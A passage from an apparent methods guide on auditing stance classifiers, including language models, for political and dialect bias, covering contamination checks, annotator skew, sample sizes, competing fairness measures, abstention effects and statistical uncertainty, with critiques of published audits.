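Lopsided label counts can also make accuracy misleading. Of the 445 users with human labels for Trump in PolitiSky24, 390 oppose him, so a classifier that always answered "against" would get 390 right, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3's 392. Recall for each stance would distinguish the two classifiers, but with only 16 Trump supporters in the set, recall for that stance is only a rough estimate.

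### Old posts and posts the model has seen

The most recent posts in the table date from November 2024, and the SemEval tweets are about a decade old. The people, quarrels and nicknames in a test set go out of date. Li and colleagues measured a related effect with BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets. After training on 2016 tweets about Sanders, it scored 66.5 out of 100 on 2020 tweets about him. Training on 2020 tweets raised the score to 78.1. For Trump, the scores were 73.6 and 82.5.

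Age explains only part of the difference, because the older training sets were also smaller. The 2016 data contained at most 1,366 tweets about Sanders, compared with 5,056 in the 2020 training set. The result also concerns training data, and a prompted model may know both elections well. Its score on 2016 tweets still doesn't show how well it handles this year's slang. An auditor can check this directly by labeling some current posts and comparing the model's recall on them with its recall on older posts about the same politician with the same stance. If recall is lower on the current posts, the auditor should rely on those.

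The SemEval and P-Stance texts and labels have been online for years, so a language model may have been trained on them, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorized the labels could have high recall for both supporters and opponents, which would hide a skew that appears on new posts. Public availability alone does not prove that a particular model has memorized the labels.

One way to test whether a post was in a model's training data is to give the model the first half and ask it to continue. If it reproduces a distinctive second half word for word, the training data probably included the text, though it may not have included the label. If it doesn't, the text may still have been in the training data, because a model can be influenced by a text it cannot reproduce.

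Another test reverses the stance with a small edit, as in this invented pair:

> Four more years of her? Yes please. My sister is already printing the posters.

> Four more years of her? No thanks. My sister is already printing the posters.

If the model keeps giving the original label after such edits, it may have memorized the post or missed the edit. Making similar edits to posts the model has never seen helps separate the two explanations, since it cannot have memorized those posts.

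The best safeguard is to use posts written after the model's training data ends and to keep their labels private. The auditor should also switch off web search, which could lead the model to the published answers. A SemEval tweet used as an example in the survey by Pangtey and colleagues ends with #SemST. This hashtag identifies the competition, so the auditor should remove it before testing.

### One country's politics

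*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) noted that stance research has concentrated on American controversies such as abortion and gun control. The political datasets in the table also have an American focus. The SemEval researchers chose targets familiar to Americans, and the P-Stance annotators had to live in the United States.

Good results on these sets are weak evidence about politics elsewhere. In a country with six parliamentary parties, a post against the governing centre-right party might come from the left or from the radical right. Sorting authors into two sides would combine groups that write very differently, and a classifier might classify only one of them accurately. An audit there should count posts by the author's party and compare recall across parties.

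Before using a public dataset, an auditor can compare the country, language and platform of its posts with those of the texts the classifier will label. Any combination missing from the dataset will go untested. Translating American posts fills the gap only superficially, because their references are still American. The survey by Pangtey and colleagues compares more than 40 stance datasets in several languages and is a good place to look for a closer match.

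### Different rules and different annotators

Two datasets can give the same post different labels because their rules differ. Under the SemEval instructions, echoing someone else's favourable view counts as "favour", while the PolitiSky24 guidelines put news shared without a personal opinion under "neither". A post that shares a news story praising Harris without comment could therefore be labelled "favour" in one and "neither" in the other. Some of the neutral users whom DeepSeek-V3 mistook for supporters might have counted as supporters under SemEval's rules.

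In *Is my stance the same as your stance?*, Ng and Carley (2022) examined seven English Twitter datasets. Models trained on one dataset and tested on another had an average F1 of only 0.33, while a model trained on all seven combined reached 0.69. They also found inconsistent annotations within and between datasets. Differences in targets and vocabulary would also lower the cross-dataset score, so the 0.33 does not reflect label disagreement alone. In *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, Reuver (2024) found that modelling choices that helped on some datasets did not consistently help on others, and recommended testing on several datasets.

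Annotators can also agree because they share an outlook. PolitiSky24 relied on three male experts aged 26, 27 and 32. P-Stance selected workers by residence, experience and approval rating, but not by politics. Its researchers labelled some tweets themselves and discarded all the work of anyone who disagreed with them on more than 25% of those tweets. SemEval had a similar rule. Such checks catch careless workers but can also exclude people who interpret political posts differently from the researchers.

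To check for a shared outlook, an auditor can ask people on the political left and right to relabel about 100 posts from the public set, using the rules the classifier is meant to follow. If the two groups disagree mostly about one side's posts, the published labels are a poor basis for measuring political skew. If both groups disagree with the published labels, the rules are the more likely cause.

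### Building a small test set

For a two-party system, the simplest design has four groups of posts: those supporting left-wing politicians, those opposing them, those supporting right-wing politicians, and those opposing them. Each group should cover several politicians. The posts should come from the stream the classifier will handle, with no more than one from each author, because posts by the same person tend to produce the same errors.

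A random sample may contain few posts from the rarer groups. Searching for slogans and nicknames used by both sides will find more, but the auditor should keep some randomly drawn posts in each group to include less obvious opinions. The auditor should not use the classifier under audit to select posts, because it would tend to find the supporters and opponents it already detects, which would inflate its measured recall.

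The number of posts needed depends on the smallest gap that matters. To detect a difference between recalls p₁ and p₂, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real gap, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size. For recalls of 0.80 and 0.70:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 291

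The four groups therefore need 1,164 posts in total. The number per group falls to 138 if the recalls are 0.95 and 0.85, and rises to 389 if they are 0.55 and 0.45. With 100 posts per group, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. Comparing the 16 Trump supporters in PolitiSky24 with its 219 Harris supporters would reliably detect only gaps of roughly 30 points or more.

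Finding the posts may take longer than testing the classifier. About 17% of the SemEval tweets about Clinton support her. At that rate, an auditor would have to label about 1,760 randomly drawn posts to find 291 supportive ones. Adding 291 posts about each side's politicians that take no stance would show whether the classifier wrongly assigns a stance more often for one side. The test set would then total 1,746 posts.

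Five annotators per post, with at least two from each political side, would give a usable majority in most cases. They should work independently and see only the information the classifier receives, not its output. Written rules should cover shared news, reluctant votes and support for a politician's party. "Neutral", "mixed" and "no clue" should be separate options, even if the auditor later merges them into "neither".

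The auditor should store each annotator's label along with their politics, and keep the disputed posts. The auditor can then report recall separately for posts on which at least four annotators agreed and posts with a narrower majority. It is also worth recalculating the partisan gap using only the left-leaning annotators' labels, then only the right-leaning annotators'. If the gap changes direction between the two, the test has not shown which side the classifier favours.

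With five annotators per post, 1,746 posts require 8,730 judgements, or about 49 hours at 20 seconds each, not counting the search for rare posts. If the auditor needs only the average partisan gap across supporters and opponents, 146 posts in each of the four main groups are enough to detect a 10-point gap. However, if the classifier misses more of the right's supporters but more of the left's opponents, the two gaps can cancel out in the average.

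## Choosing a fairness measure

Once the posts have reference labels, an auditor has to decide which differences between the political sides matter. Researchers have proposed several fairness measures, and the same classifier can pass one and fail another.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts by left-leaning authors and 1,000 by right-leaning authors, all taking a position on one policy. Of these, 800 posts from the left and 300 from the right favour the policy. The classifier has a recall of 0.9 for "favour" and 0.8 for "against" in both groups, and for now it never predicts "neither".

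| Side and reference label | Output: favour | Output: against |
|---|---|---|
| Left, favour (800 posts) | 720 | 80 |
| Left, against (200 posts) | 40 | 160 |
| Right, favour (300 posts) | 270 | 30 |
| Right, against (700 posts) | 140 | 560 |

Every gap below is the figure for the left minus the figure for the right.

### Equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had decisions such as lending in mind, where one outcome is an advantage. Equal opportunity holds if people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. For stance, it means that the classifier finds the same share of supporters on each side:

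Equal opportunity gap for "favour" = P(output favour | truly favour, left) − P(output favour | truly favour, right)

Neither stance is an advantage in itself, so an auditor also needs the same gap calculated for "against" instead of "favour". *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* reports both gaps. Both are zero in the example. A public body sorting responses to a consultation would care most about these gaps, because each respondent's view should have the same chance of being recorded correctly.

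The two gaps are more informative together. If both are positive, the classifier does worse on right-leaning authors whichever stance they take, perhaps because it handles their slang poorly. If the gap is positive for "favour" and negative for "against", the classifier more often misses supporters on the right and opponents on the left, so it may be inferring stance from an author's politics.

Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter condition, equalized odds, under which the output may depend on the group only through the true label. With two labels, this is the same as having no recall gap for either stance. With three, it also requires that missed posts receive each wrong label at the same rate in both groups. A classifier might miss 10% of supporters on both the left and the right, but label the missed left-wing supporters "neither" and the missed right-wing supporters "against".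 Recall for "favour" would be equal, but only the right-wing supporters would be wrongly counted as opponents.

### Predictive parity

Someone who uses individual labels needs to know how often they are right. Predictive parity holds when precision is the same on both sides:

Predictive parity gap for "favour" = P(truly favour | output favour, left) − P(truly favour | output favour, right)

Of the 760 left-leaning posts that the classifier labelled "favour", 720 did favour the policy, a precision of 94.7%. For right-leaning posts, the figure was 270 of 410, or 65.9%. A journalist looking for right-leaning supporters of the policy to quote would therefore find that about a third of the candidates oppose it. The imbalance is reversed for "against", where precision is 66.7% on the left and 94.9% on the right.

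The classifier has the same error rates on both sides, so the difference comes from the numbers of supporters and opponents. It mislabels a fifth of opponents as supporters, which produces 40 false supporters from the left's 200 opponents and 140 from the right's 700. The false supporters on the right are also mixed with far fewer real ones than on the left.

### Why the two conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this relationship into one equation. With p as the true share of supporters in a group, it reads:

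False favour rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall for favour

The false favour rate is the share of opponents whom the classifier labels "favour". If p differs between the groups, a classifier with equal precision and equal recall in both must have different false favour rates. For example, if the classifier kept its recall of 0.9 but had to reach 94.7% precision on the right, as it does on the left, it could mislabel only 2.1% of right-leaning opponents, compared with 20% of left-leaning ones.

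Chouldechova explained a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

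In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for probability scores, such as a 70% chance that a post is in favour. They set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the posts scored at 70% really are in favour. True supporters should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should true opponents. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of supporters or the classifier can predict perfectly.

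A more accurate classifier reduces the conflict. With a recall of 0.99 for "favour" and 0.98 for "against" on both sides, precision for "favour" would be 99.5% on the left and 95.5% on the right. For most classifiers, though, the auditor has to choose between the measures, and using precision alone can reward stereotyping. The table compares the classifier above with an invented one that relies on the author's politics when guessing their stance.

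| Result (left / right) | Equal recall | Guesses from politics |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for favour | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.70 |
| Recall for against | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
| Precision for favour | 94.7% / 65.9% | 92.7% / 85.7% |
| Accuracy | 88% / 83% | 90% / 87.5% |
| Reported support | 76% / 41% | 82% / 24.5% |

The guessing classifier is more accurate on both sides, and its precision gap is 7 points instead of 29. But it misclassifies 30% of the authors who disagree with most of their own side, and only the equal opportunity gaps, +25 and −25 points, show this. The classifier with equal recall is better for studying disagreement within a party.

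A precision gap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is skewed, but it still matters to people who rely on the labels. Publishing precision separately for each side can warn them about the gap.

### The left–right F1 gap

Researchers usually score stance classifiers by F1, so comparing F1 between the sides is an obvious step:

Left–right F1 gap = F1 on left-leaning posts − F1 on right-leaning posts

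A gap in F1 also depends on how many supporters each side has, because F1 includes precision. In the example, F1 for "favour" is 0.92 on the left and 0.76 on the right, a gap of 16 points. F1 for "against" is 0.73 on the left and 0.87 on the right, a gap of 14 points in the other direction. Macro-F1 averages the two scores and differs by 1 point between the sides. Micro-F1, which pools all the labels and here equals accuracy, differs by 5 points. An F1 gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states which version of F1 was used.

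Ng and colleagues used micro-F1. When all the posts in a group share one label, as on each side of their SemEval comparison, micro-F1 equals recall for that label. The left–right gap in that comparison is therefore the difference between recall for "favour" and recall for "against".

The F1 gap is useful mainly for comparison with published results. An auditor who reports it should print recall next to it.

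### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the classifier to give a label equally often in both groups:

Demographic parity gap = P(output favour | left) − P(output favour | right)

The classifier labels 76% of left-leaning posts and 41% of right-leaning posts "favour", a gap of 35 points. A perfect classifier would do worse on this measure, because the true gap is 50 points. To reach zero, a classifier would have to wrongly label right-leaning posts "favour" or miss left-leaning posts that do favour the target. These errors would erase the difference of opinion that most stance research is meant to measure.

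Hardt and colleagues made the same objection, that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. They added that it doesn't guarantee fairness, since a lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Chouldechova thought demographic parity suited hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. That argument doesn't apply to stance detection, which doesn't allocate jobs or places.

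The measure does make sense when both groups truly hold the same views. This is the case in a swap test, where the texts differ only in a name, and in a sample with equal numbers of supporters and opponents on each side. In such a balanced sample, the demographic parity gap is half the difference between the equal opportunity gaps:

Demographic parity gap = ½ × (gap for favour − gap for against)

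If the classifier is simply less accurate on one side's posts, the two gaps cancel out, so any remaining difference reflects a tendency to give one side's authors a particular label. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* used balanced samples, so demographic parity was a reasonable choice. The paper calls this measure "disparate impact", a name that other researchers use for a ratio. Under one common rule, the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. The example's ratio of 54% fails this rule, but a perfect classifier would also fail, with a ratio of 37.5%.

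### Error in the reported totals

Many users never look at individual labels. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) repeats an argument that hardly anyone who classifies the sentiment of tweets cares about a particular tweet. In *Stance Quantification*, Küçük (2021) defined the corresponding task for stance as estimating the percentages of texts that are in favour, against or neither. A poor classifier can still get these percentages right if its errors cancel out.

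The simplest estimate comes from counting the labels. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the share that this produces, which for two stances is:

Reported support = p × recall for favour + (1 − p) × (1 − recall for against)

Across all 2,000 posts, true support is 55%. The formula gives 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585, or 58.5%. The signed error is the reported share minus the true one:

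Signed error = reported support − true support

Here it is +3.5 points. The sign shows which position gained, which a pollster or newspaper publishing a single figure for public support would need to know first. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows mathematically that simple counting is rarely unbiased.

The error in estimated support also depends on the true level of support. This classifier misses 10% of supporters and counts 20% of opponents as supporters, so its errors cancel only when true support is two-thirds. It overstates support below that level and understates it above. It reports 76% instead of 80% on the left and 41% instead of 30% on the right, which shrinks the gap between the sides from 50 points to 35 even though its error rates are the same for both.

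With equal recall on both sides, the reported gap is always the true gap multiplied by the following factor:

Recall for favour + recall for against − 1 = 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7

The same factor applies to changes over time. If support fell by 10 points, the chart would show a fall of 7. A political scientist studying polarisation could therefore publish a large error even if the classifier has no equal opportunity gap.

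Errors can also make differences look larger. With the classifier that guesses from politics, the measured gap is 57.5 points instead of 50. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that misclassification can only weaken a finding. Their example is Perspective, which classifies toxic comments with 92% accuracy. Using its labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic when other factors were held constant. The relationship disappeared when they used human labels.

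A review of 48 studies that used trained text classifiers found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for misclassification. An auditor should therefore calculate the signed error for each published total and each published difference between groups.

### When "neither" hides a skew

Now suppose the classifier can decline to take a position, and answers "neither" for 10% of the left-leaning posts and 40% of the right-leaning ones, regardless of their stance. Its error rates on the rest are unchanged. If the auditor leaves out the "neither" answers, recall is still 0.9 and 0.8 on both sides, and equal opportunity appears to hold.

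But all 2,000 posts take a position, so each of these answers is a miss. Counting them lowers recall for "favour" to 0.81 on the left and 0.54 on the right, and recall for "against" to 0.72 and 0.48. The misses also distort the totals. Of the 1,500 posts that receive a stance, 930 are labelled "favour", so published support rises to 62%.

The auditor can detect this by comparing coverage, the share of posts to which the classifier assigns a stance:

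Coverage gap = P(output favour or against | takes a position, left) − P(output favour or against | takes a position, right)

In this case it is 90% minus 60%, or 30 points. The auditor should also compare how often the classifier assigns each side's stance to posts that take no position. Otherwise a model could close the coverage gap by wrongly assigning one side's stance to more posts.

Published scores can leave out a large share of the posts. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* instructed models to answer only "favor" or "against" on P-Stance, which has no neutral posts. Llama 3 8B gave another answer 61% of the time, Mistral 7B did so 22% of the time, and GPT-3.5 almost never did. The paper reports an F1 of 0.711 for Llama. If the 61% had counted as misses, Llama's F1 could not have exceeded about 0.56, so the reported score must cover only the posts it labeled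 "favor" or "against".

Newer models still overuse the middle category. Ceron and colleagues had two of them sort news articles into left, neutral and right. Qwen3.5-27B found 90% of the neutral articles, but only 61% of the articles it labeled neutral were actually neutral. Gemma4-31B had almost the same results. Both models therefore labeled about one and a half times as many articles neutral as they should have.

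Some systems abstain when they are unsure. The SemEval competition allowed this. On its official page, QCRI's *Task 6*, the organisers advised entrants that leaving a label as "UNKNOWN" might lower recall but could still be better than a wrong answer. Abstaining may improve average accuracy while one group falls further behind. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them widened from 12 points to 20.

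In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell because the model was more confident in its wrong answers for that group. The researchers chose datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts. None of the datasets involved stance, but a classifier that mistakes an angry tone for opposition could fail in the same way, since it may be most confident when it mislabels the angriest supporters as opponents.

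Sending the uncertain posts to people may not solve the problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. An auditor should test the whole process, including the human decisions.

Even with correct labels, the reported level of support depends on whether "neither" posts are included in the total. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used a language model to label 798 Reddit posts about data centres and counted 96 in favour, 246 against and 456 with no stance. Support is 12% of all the posts but 28% of those that take a position. Publishing all three counts lets readers work out either figure.

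### How certain a gap is

A measured gap varies with the posts that happen to be in the test set. For recalls r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ posts, an approximate 95% interval is:

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ]

Only posts that truly express the stance count towards n₁ and n₂. The example has 800 "favour" posts on the left and 300 on the right, so the gap for "favour" is 0 ± 4.0 points. For "against", with 200 and 700 posts, it is 0 ± 6.3 points. If the auditor had set a tolerance of 5 points beforehand, the classifier would pass for "favour". The result for "against" would be inconclusive, because the true gap could exceed 5 points even though the measured gap is not statistically significant.

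This formula is unreliable for very small groups or for recalls close to 0 or 1. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposed more cautious intervals based on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can differ from its true value. With these intervals, it would take 11,903 examples to show that a measured 5-point gap was real.

That figure assumes the largest possible variance. If the error rate is about 20%, the same method gives roughly 2,500 posts and the ordinary formula about 1,000, so a few hundred posts are too few by either calculation.

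Intervals for the totals should account for misclassification. A margin of error based only on the number of posts would be about 2.2 points for the example's 58.5%, and would leave out the 3.5-point error from misclassification.

#### Many gaps at once

An audit of ten politicians with two stances each produces 20 equal opportunity gaps. Even if the classifier were fair and the gaps independent, at least one gap would look significant at the 5% level 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.02 and the margin from 4.0 points to 6.1. Naming one or two main gaps before the audit avoids some of this increase and stops anyone from picking the worst result afterwards.

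#### Averages of absolute gaps

Researchers who reduce 20 gaps to one score often drop the signs before averaging, so that a gap of +10 doesn't cancel one of −10. The average is then above zero even for a perfectly fair classifier, because chance produces gaps in both directions that no longer cancel. For such a classifier, the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error, which is the square-root term in the interval formula. With a true recall of 0.8 and 50 posts per group, that is 6.4 points. Averaging over more politicians makes the score steadier but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

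The dialect results in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* are hard to interpret because chance alone could produce much of the measured gap. The models' average absolute gaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. The balanced data had 339 posts per dialect, or about 56 for each politician and stance if evenly spread. At a recall of 0.8, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.04 to 0.06, depending on how much noise the researchers removed by averaging over repeated samples. The lowest score is therefore no evidence of bias, and the others are weaker evidence than they appear.

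A significance test doesn't help if it compares absolute gaps with zero. Ng and colleagues report a significant left–right difference for every model they tested, including Llama-2 13B, whose gaps ran in opposite directions on different datasets. Its published scores give 12 gaps. The t-statistic is 0.1 for the signed gaps, which average about 1 point, and about 4.7 for their absolute values, close to the 4.87 in the paper. Ng and colleagues therefore appear to have tested absolute gaps, and almost any model would show a significant difference on that test.

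Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every summary of group differences they examined was biased upward, including the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a country has six parties, true recall is 0.8 for each party's supporters, and the test set includes 100 supporters of each party. Measured recall for the best and worst parties would still differ by about 10 points on average. RStd, the standard deviation of recall across stance labels, is also biased upward.

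For the variance of scores across K groups, the researchers give a simple correction:

Corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) × Σ (standard error of each group's score)²

Putting a confidence interval around the result is harder. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws random samples of posts from the test set and recalculates the score, but each redraw adds more chance variation. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 and no true differences between groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true value, even with the correction. Subtracting the variation added by redrawing as well raised the share of intervals that contained it to 99.7%.

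A simpler check is to shuffle the left and right labels among posts with the same reference stance and recalculate the average absolute gap, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The shuffled results show what chance alone would produce. If the real average is no larger than most of them, the audit has not found a difference between the sides. Posts by the same author should be shuffled as a group.

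### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | Main measure | Result in the 2,000-post example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting responses to a consultation | Equal opportunity gaps for favour and against | 0 and 0 |
| Quoting or acting on single posts | Precision on each side | 94.7% and 65.9% for favour |
| Publishing overall support | Signed error in the total | +3.5 points |
| Comparing support between the sides | Signed error in the difference | −15 points |
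| Comparing with published scores | Left–right F1 gap, with recall | 1 to 16 points, depending on the version |
| Testing identical texts or balanced groups | Demographic parity gap | Unsuitable, because the true gap is 50 points |
| Using a classifier that can answer "neither" | Coverage gap, with misses counted in recall | 0, or 30 points in the version with abstentions |

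## Testing on labelled posts: errors by political side, dialect and writing style

A labelled-post audit compares a classifier's errors on different groups of real posts, using human labels as the reference. The groups may be political sides, dialects or levels of reading difficulty. Two published audits, one of political side and one of dialect and writing style, found gaps between groups, but other causes could explain much of the gaps in each.

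### Running the comparison

The auditor first sorts the posts by political side and stance, without looking at the classifier's output. The auditor also checks the reference labels at this stage, because they can be skewed too. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes an experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the United States, in which annotators' ideology or political knowledge could interfere with their judgement of political stances.

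The auditor then needs to balance the groups, since a large group would otherwise dominate the result. The auditor can draw the same number of posts from each group, or calculate recall within each group and give every group the same weight. The second method is usually better because it uses all the posts.

The classifier should label the posts with the same model version, prompt and target wording as in real use. It should receive one post at a time, so that earlier posts cannot influence later labels. The auditor should keep the full replies, because extracting a label from a reply can add errors. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small language models with a program that could fall back on the last valid label in a reply. Under that rule, "I can't tell whether the author is in favour or against" would count as "against".

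Next, the auditor compares the errors in each group. Totals are not enough, because opposite errors can cancel out. Zephyr, one of Kotte's models, labelled 43% of a set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the right share, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

The table shows invented results for a balanced set of 1,200 posts.

| Group (300 posts each) | Correct | Opposite stance | "Neither" or no answer | Recall |
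|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a left-wing politician | 243 | 15 | 42 | 0.81 |
| Supports a right-wing politician | 222 | 18 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Opposes a right-wing politician | 204 | 24 | 72 | 0.68 |
| Opposes a left-wing politician | 183 | 27 | 90 | 0.61 |

Recall is 7 points higher for the left among both supportive posts (0.81 against 0.74) and hostile posts (0.68 against 0.61). The average gap of 7 points has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hostile posts alone would have been inconclusive, because their margin of error is 8 points.

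If the auditor had collected only posts about left-wing politicians, supporters would represent the left and opponents the right, and the gap between the two sides would be 20 points (0.81 minus 0.61). Thirteen of those points would come from the classifier's difficulty with opposition of any kind.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning posts

Ng and colleagues compared errors by political side for GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Each model labelled posts from SemEval, Elections2016 and BASIL using four prompts. The first gave only the task, the second added the target and some context, the third asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth asked the model to reason about the text's political bias before its stance.

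The researchers reported a statistically significant gap in every dataset. The table averages the preprint's scores over the four prompts. A positive gap means the models did better on left-leaning posts.

| Dataset | Left-leaning / right-leaning items | Gap, all eight models | Gap, seven open models | Gap, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | 170 / 153 | +9 points | +9 points | +7 points |
| SemEval | 639 / 1,342 | +23 points | +28 points | −11 points |
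| Elections2016 | 690 / 1,111 | −20 points | −24 points | +6 points |

The preprint's prose reverses the directions for the two tweet datasets, and the published version's abstract mentions differences between datasets but gives no direction. The preprint also lists the same four overall scores for GPT-3.5 on both tweet datasets, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Ng and colleagues released the models' labels, so anyone citing a direction should recalculate it from those.

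#### Side or label?

Even if the direction of the SemEval gap were settled, the gap would be weak evidence of political bias. Side and label coincide in that comparison, so the gap could arise simply because a model uses one label more readily than the other.

Kotte's results make this explanation more plausible. Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled 280 of the SemEval tweets about abortion. People had marked 67.5% of them "against", but Zephyr gave that label to only 27.9%, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each gave it to 43.9%. Even if all those labels were correct, Zephyr must have missed at least 59% of the "against" tweets, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 at least 35%. All three models used "neither" too often instead.

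This fits the preprint's table better than its prose, because in the table open models identify supporters more easily than opponents. GPT-3.5 identified opponents more easily under three of the four prompts. That would be consistent with overusing the label "against", as GPT-3.5 seemed to do in the tests of tone described earlier.

Kotte calls the pattern "neutrality bias", a drift away from strong positions. But opposition to legal abortion is labelled "against" and is also a right-leaning view, so these tweets don't show whether a model tends to avoid the label or fails to recognise the view.

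An auditor could separate these two explanations by reversing the target and asking for the stance of the same tweets towards "a ban on abortion", which most opponents of legal abortion would favour. If the model now classifies these opponents' tweets correctly, its difficulty was with the label "against". If not, it probably has trouble with what they write. People would need to relabel the tweets for the new target, because someone can dislike abortion without wanting a ban.

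#### What Elections2016 adds

Elections2016 is a better test because both stance labels occur on each political side. Its right-leaning posts support Trump or oppose Clinton, and its left-leaning posts support Clinton or oppose Trump.

A general difficulty with recognising "against" stances is unlikely to explain the 24-point advantage for the right on Elections2016. On SemEval, the open models' recall was 28 points higher for "favour" than for "against". A difference of that size would produce the 24-point gap only if almost all right-leaning posts were supportive and almost all left-leaning posts were hostile. In the SemEval tweets about the same two candidates, attacks made up 79% of the right-leaning stances and 65% of the left-leaning ones. If Elections2016 has a similar mix, difficulty with "against" would slightly favour the left.

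The gap therefore probably has another cause. The models may have been worse at classifying posts about one of the candidates. They may also have confused the two, since each tweet in this dataset has labels for a pair of candidates. Separate recall figures for each candidate and stance would help to decide between these explanations, and could show whether the gap has anything to do with politics, but the paper doesn't give them.

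#### Were the models really alike?

Ng and colleagues concluded that all the models had roughly the same bias because no two models' gaps differed significantly across all the datasets and prompts. But that comparison combines gaps that point in opposite directions. For the open models, a large gap in favour of the left on SemEval mostly cancels a large gap in favour of the right on Elections2016. GPT-3.5 has smaller gaps in the reverse directions, which also cancel. Each model's average gap is therefore between 1 and 10 points.

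GPT-3.5's gap differs from the open models' average by about 40 points on SemEval and about 30 points on Elections2016. An auditor choosing between models should compare them on the same posts, one dataset at a time.

By contrast, the agreement between models on BASIL looks stronger than it is. The models did better on left-leaning articles in 31 of the 32 comparisons and equally well on both sides in the other, but all were tested on the same few hundred articles. With 170 articles on one side and 153 on the other, a single model's gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the average gap of 9 points could come from a handful of articles that happened to be difficult. Reducing that uncertainty would require more articles rather than more models.

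#### Asking the model to consider bias

The researchers hoped that a model would treat the sides more equally if it first reasoned about a text's political bias, but they concluded that this prompt made its treatment less equal. The published scores don't support either view. The average gap between the sides, regardless of which side it favoured, was 24 points when the prompt gave only the task and 21 or 22 points with each of the other three prompts, including this one.

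The models scored lower on news articles with the bias prompt, averaging 0.34 on BASIL, versus 0.49 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The two prompts tied at 0.57 on SemEval, and the bias prompt was slightly ahead on Elections2016, at 0.52 to 0.48.

#### Changing the name of the target

Ng and colleagues also changed how the prompt named Trump and Clinton, but kept the posts the same. They misspelt the names, used only surnames, replaced them with a phrase such as "Republican candidate", or added the party or the office to the full name. The seven open models then labelled the posts again.

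Changing how the target was named made little difference on average. With the prompt that supplied context, the mean score was 0.39 for the normal name, 0.40 for the name with the party or office added, 0.38 for the party alone and 0.37 for the surname alone. The party-alone and surname-alone versions still differed significantly from almost all the others.

Some individual models changed more than the averages show. Falcon-40B's score for Trump on Elections2016 fell from 0.53 when the prompt used his full name to 0.37 when it used his surname. Its score for Clinton on BASIL rose from 0.36 to 0.74 when the prompt used her party and name, although that figure may be based on few articles.

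These scores measure accuracy rather than the gap between the sides, so they don't show whether renaming a target changes that gap. But they mean that the results of an audit run with "Donald Trump" may not hold if the classifier is later given "Trump".

### African American English

*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* grouped posts by dialect and reading difficulty rather than political side. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5 on existing datasets of stance-labelled posts.

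For dialect, an automatic tagger estimated whether each P-Stance tweet was in African American English, standard American English or one of two other varieties. It marked 339 tweets as African American English and 20,575 as standard. The researchers drew 1,000 samples, each with equal numbers of tweets from both dialects and equal numbers for and against the target, and averaged the equal opportunity gaps across the samples.

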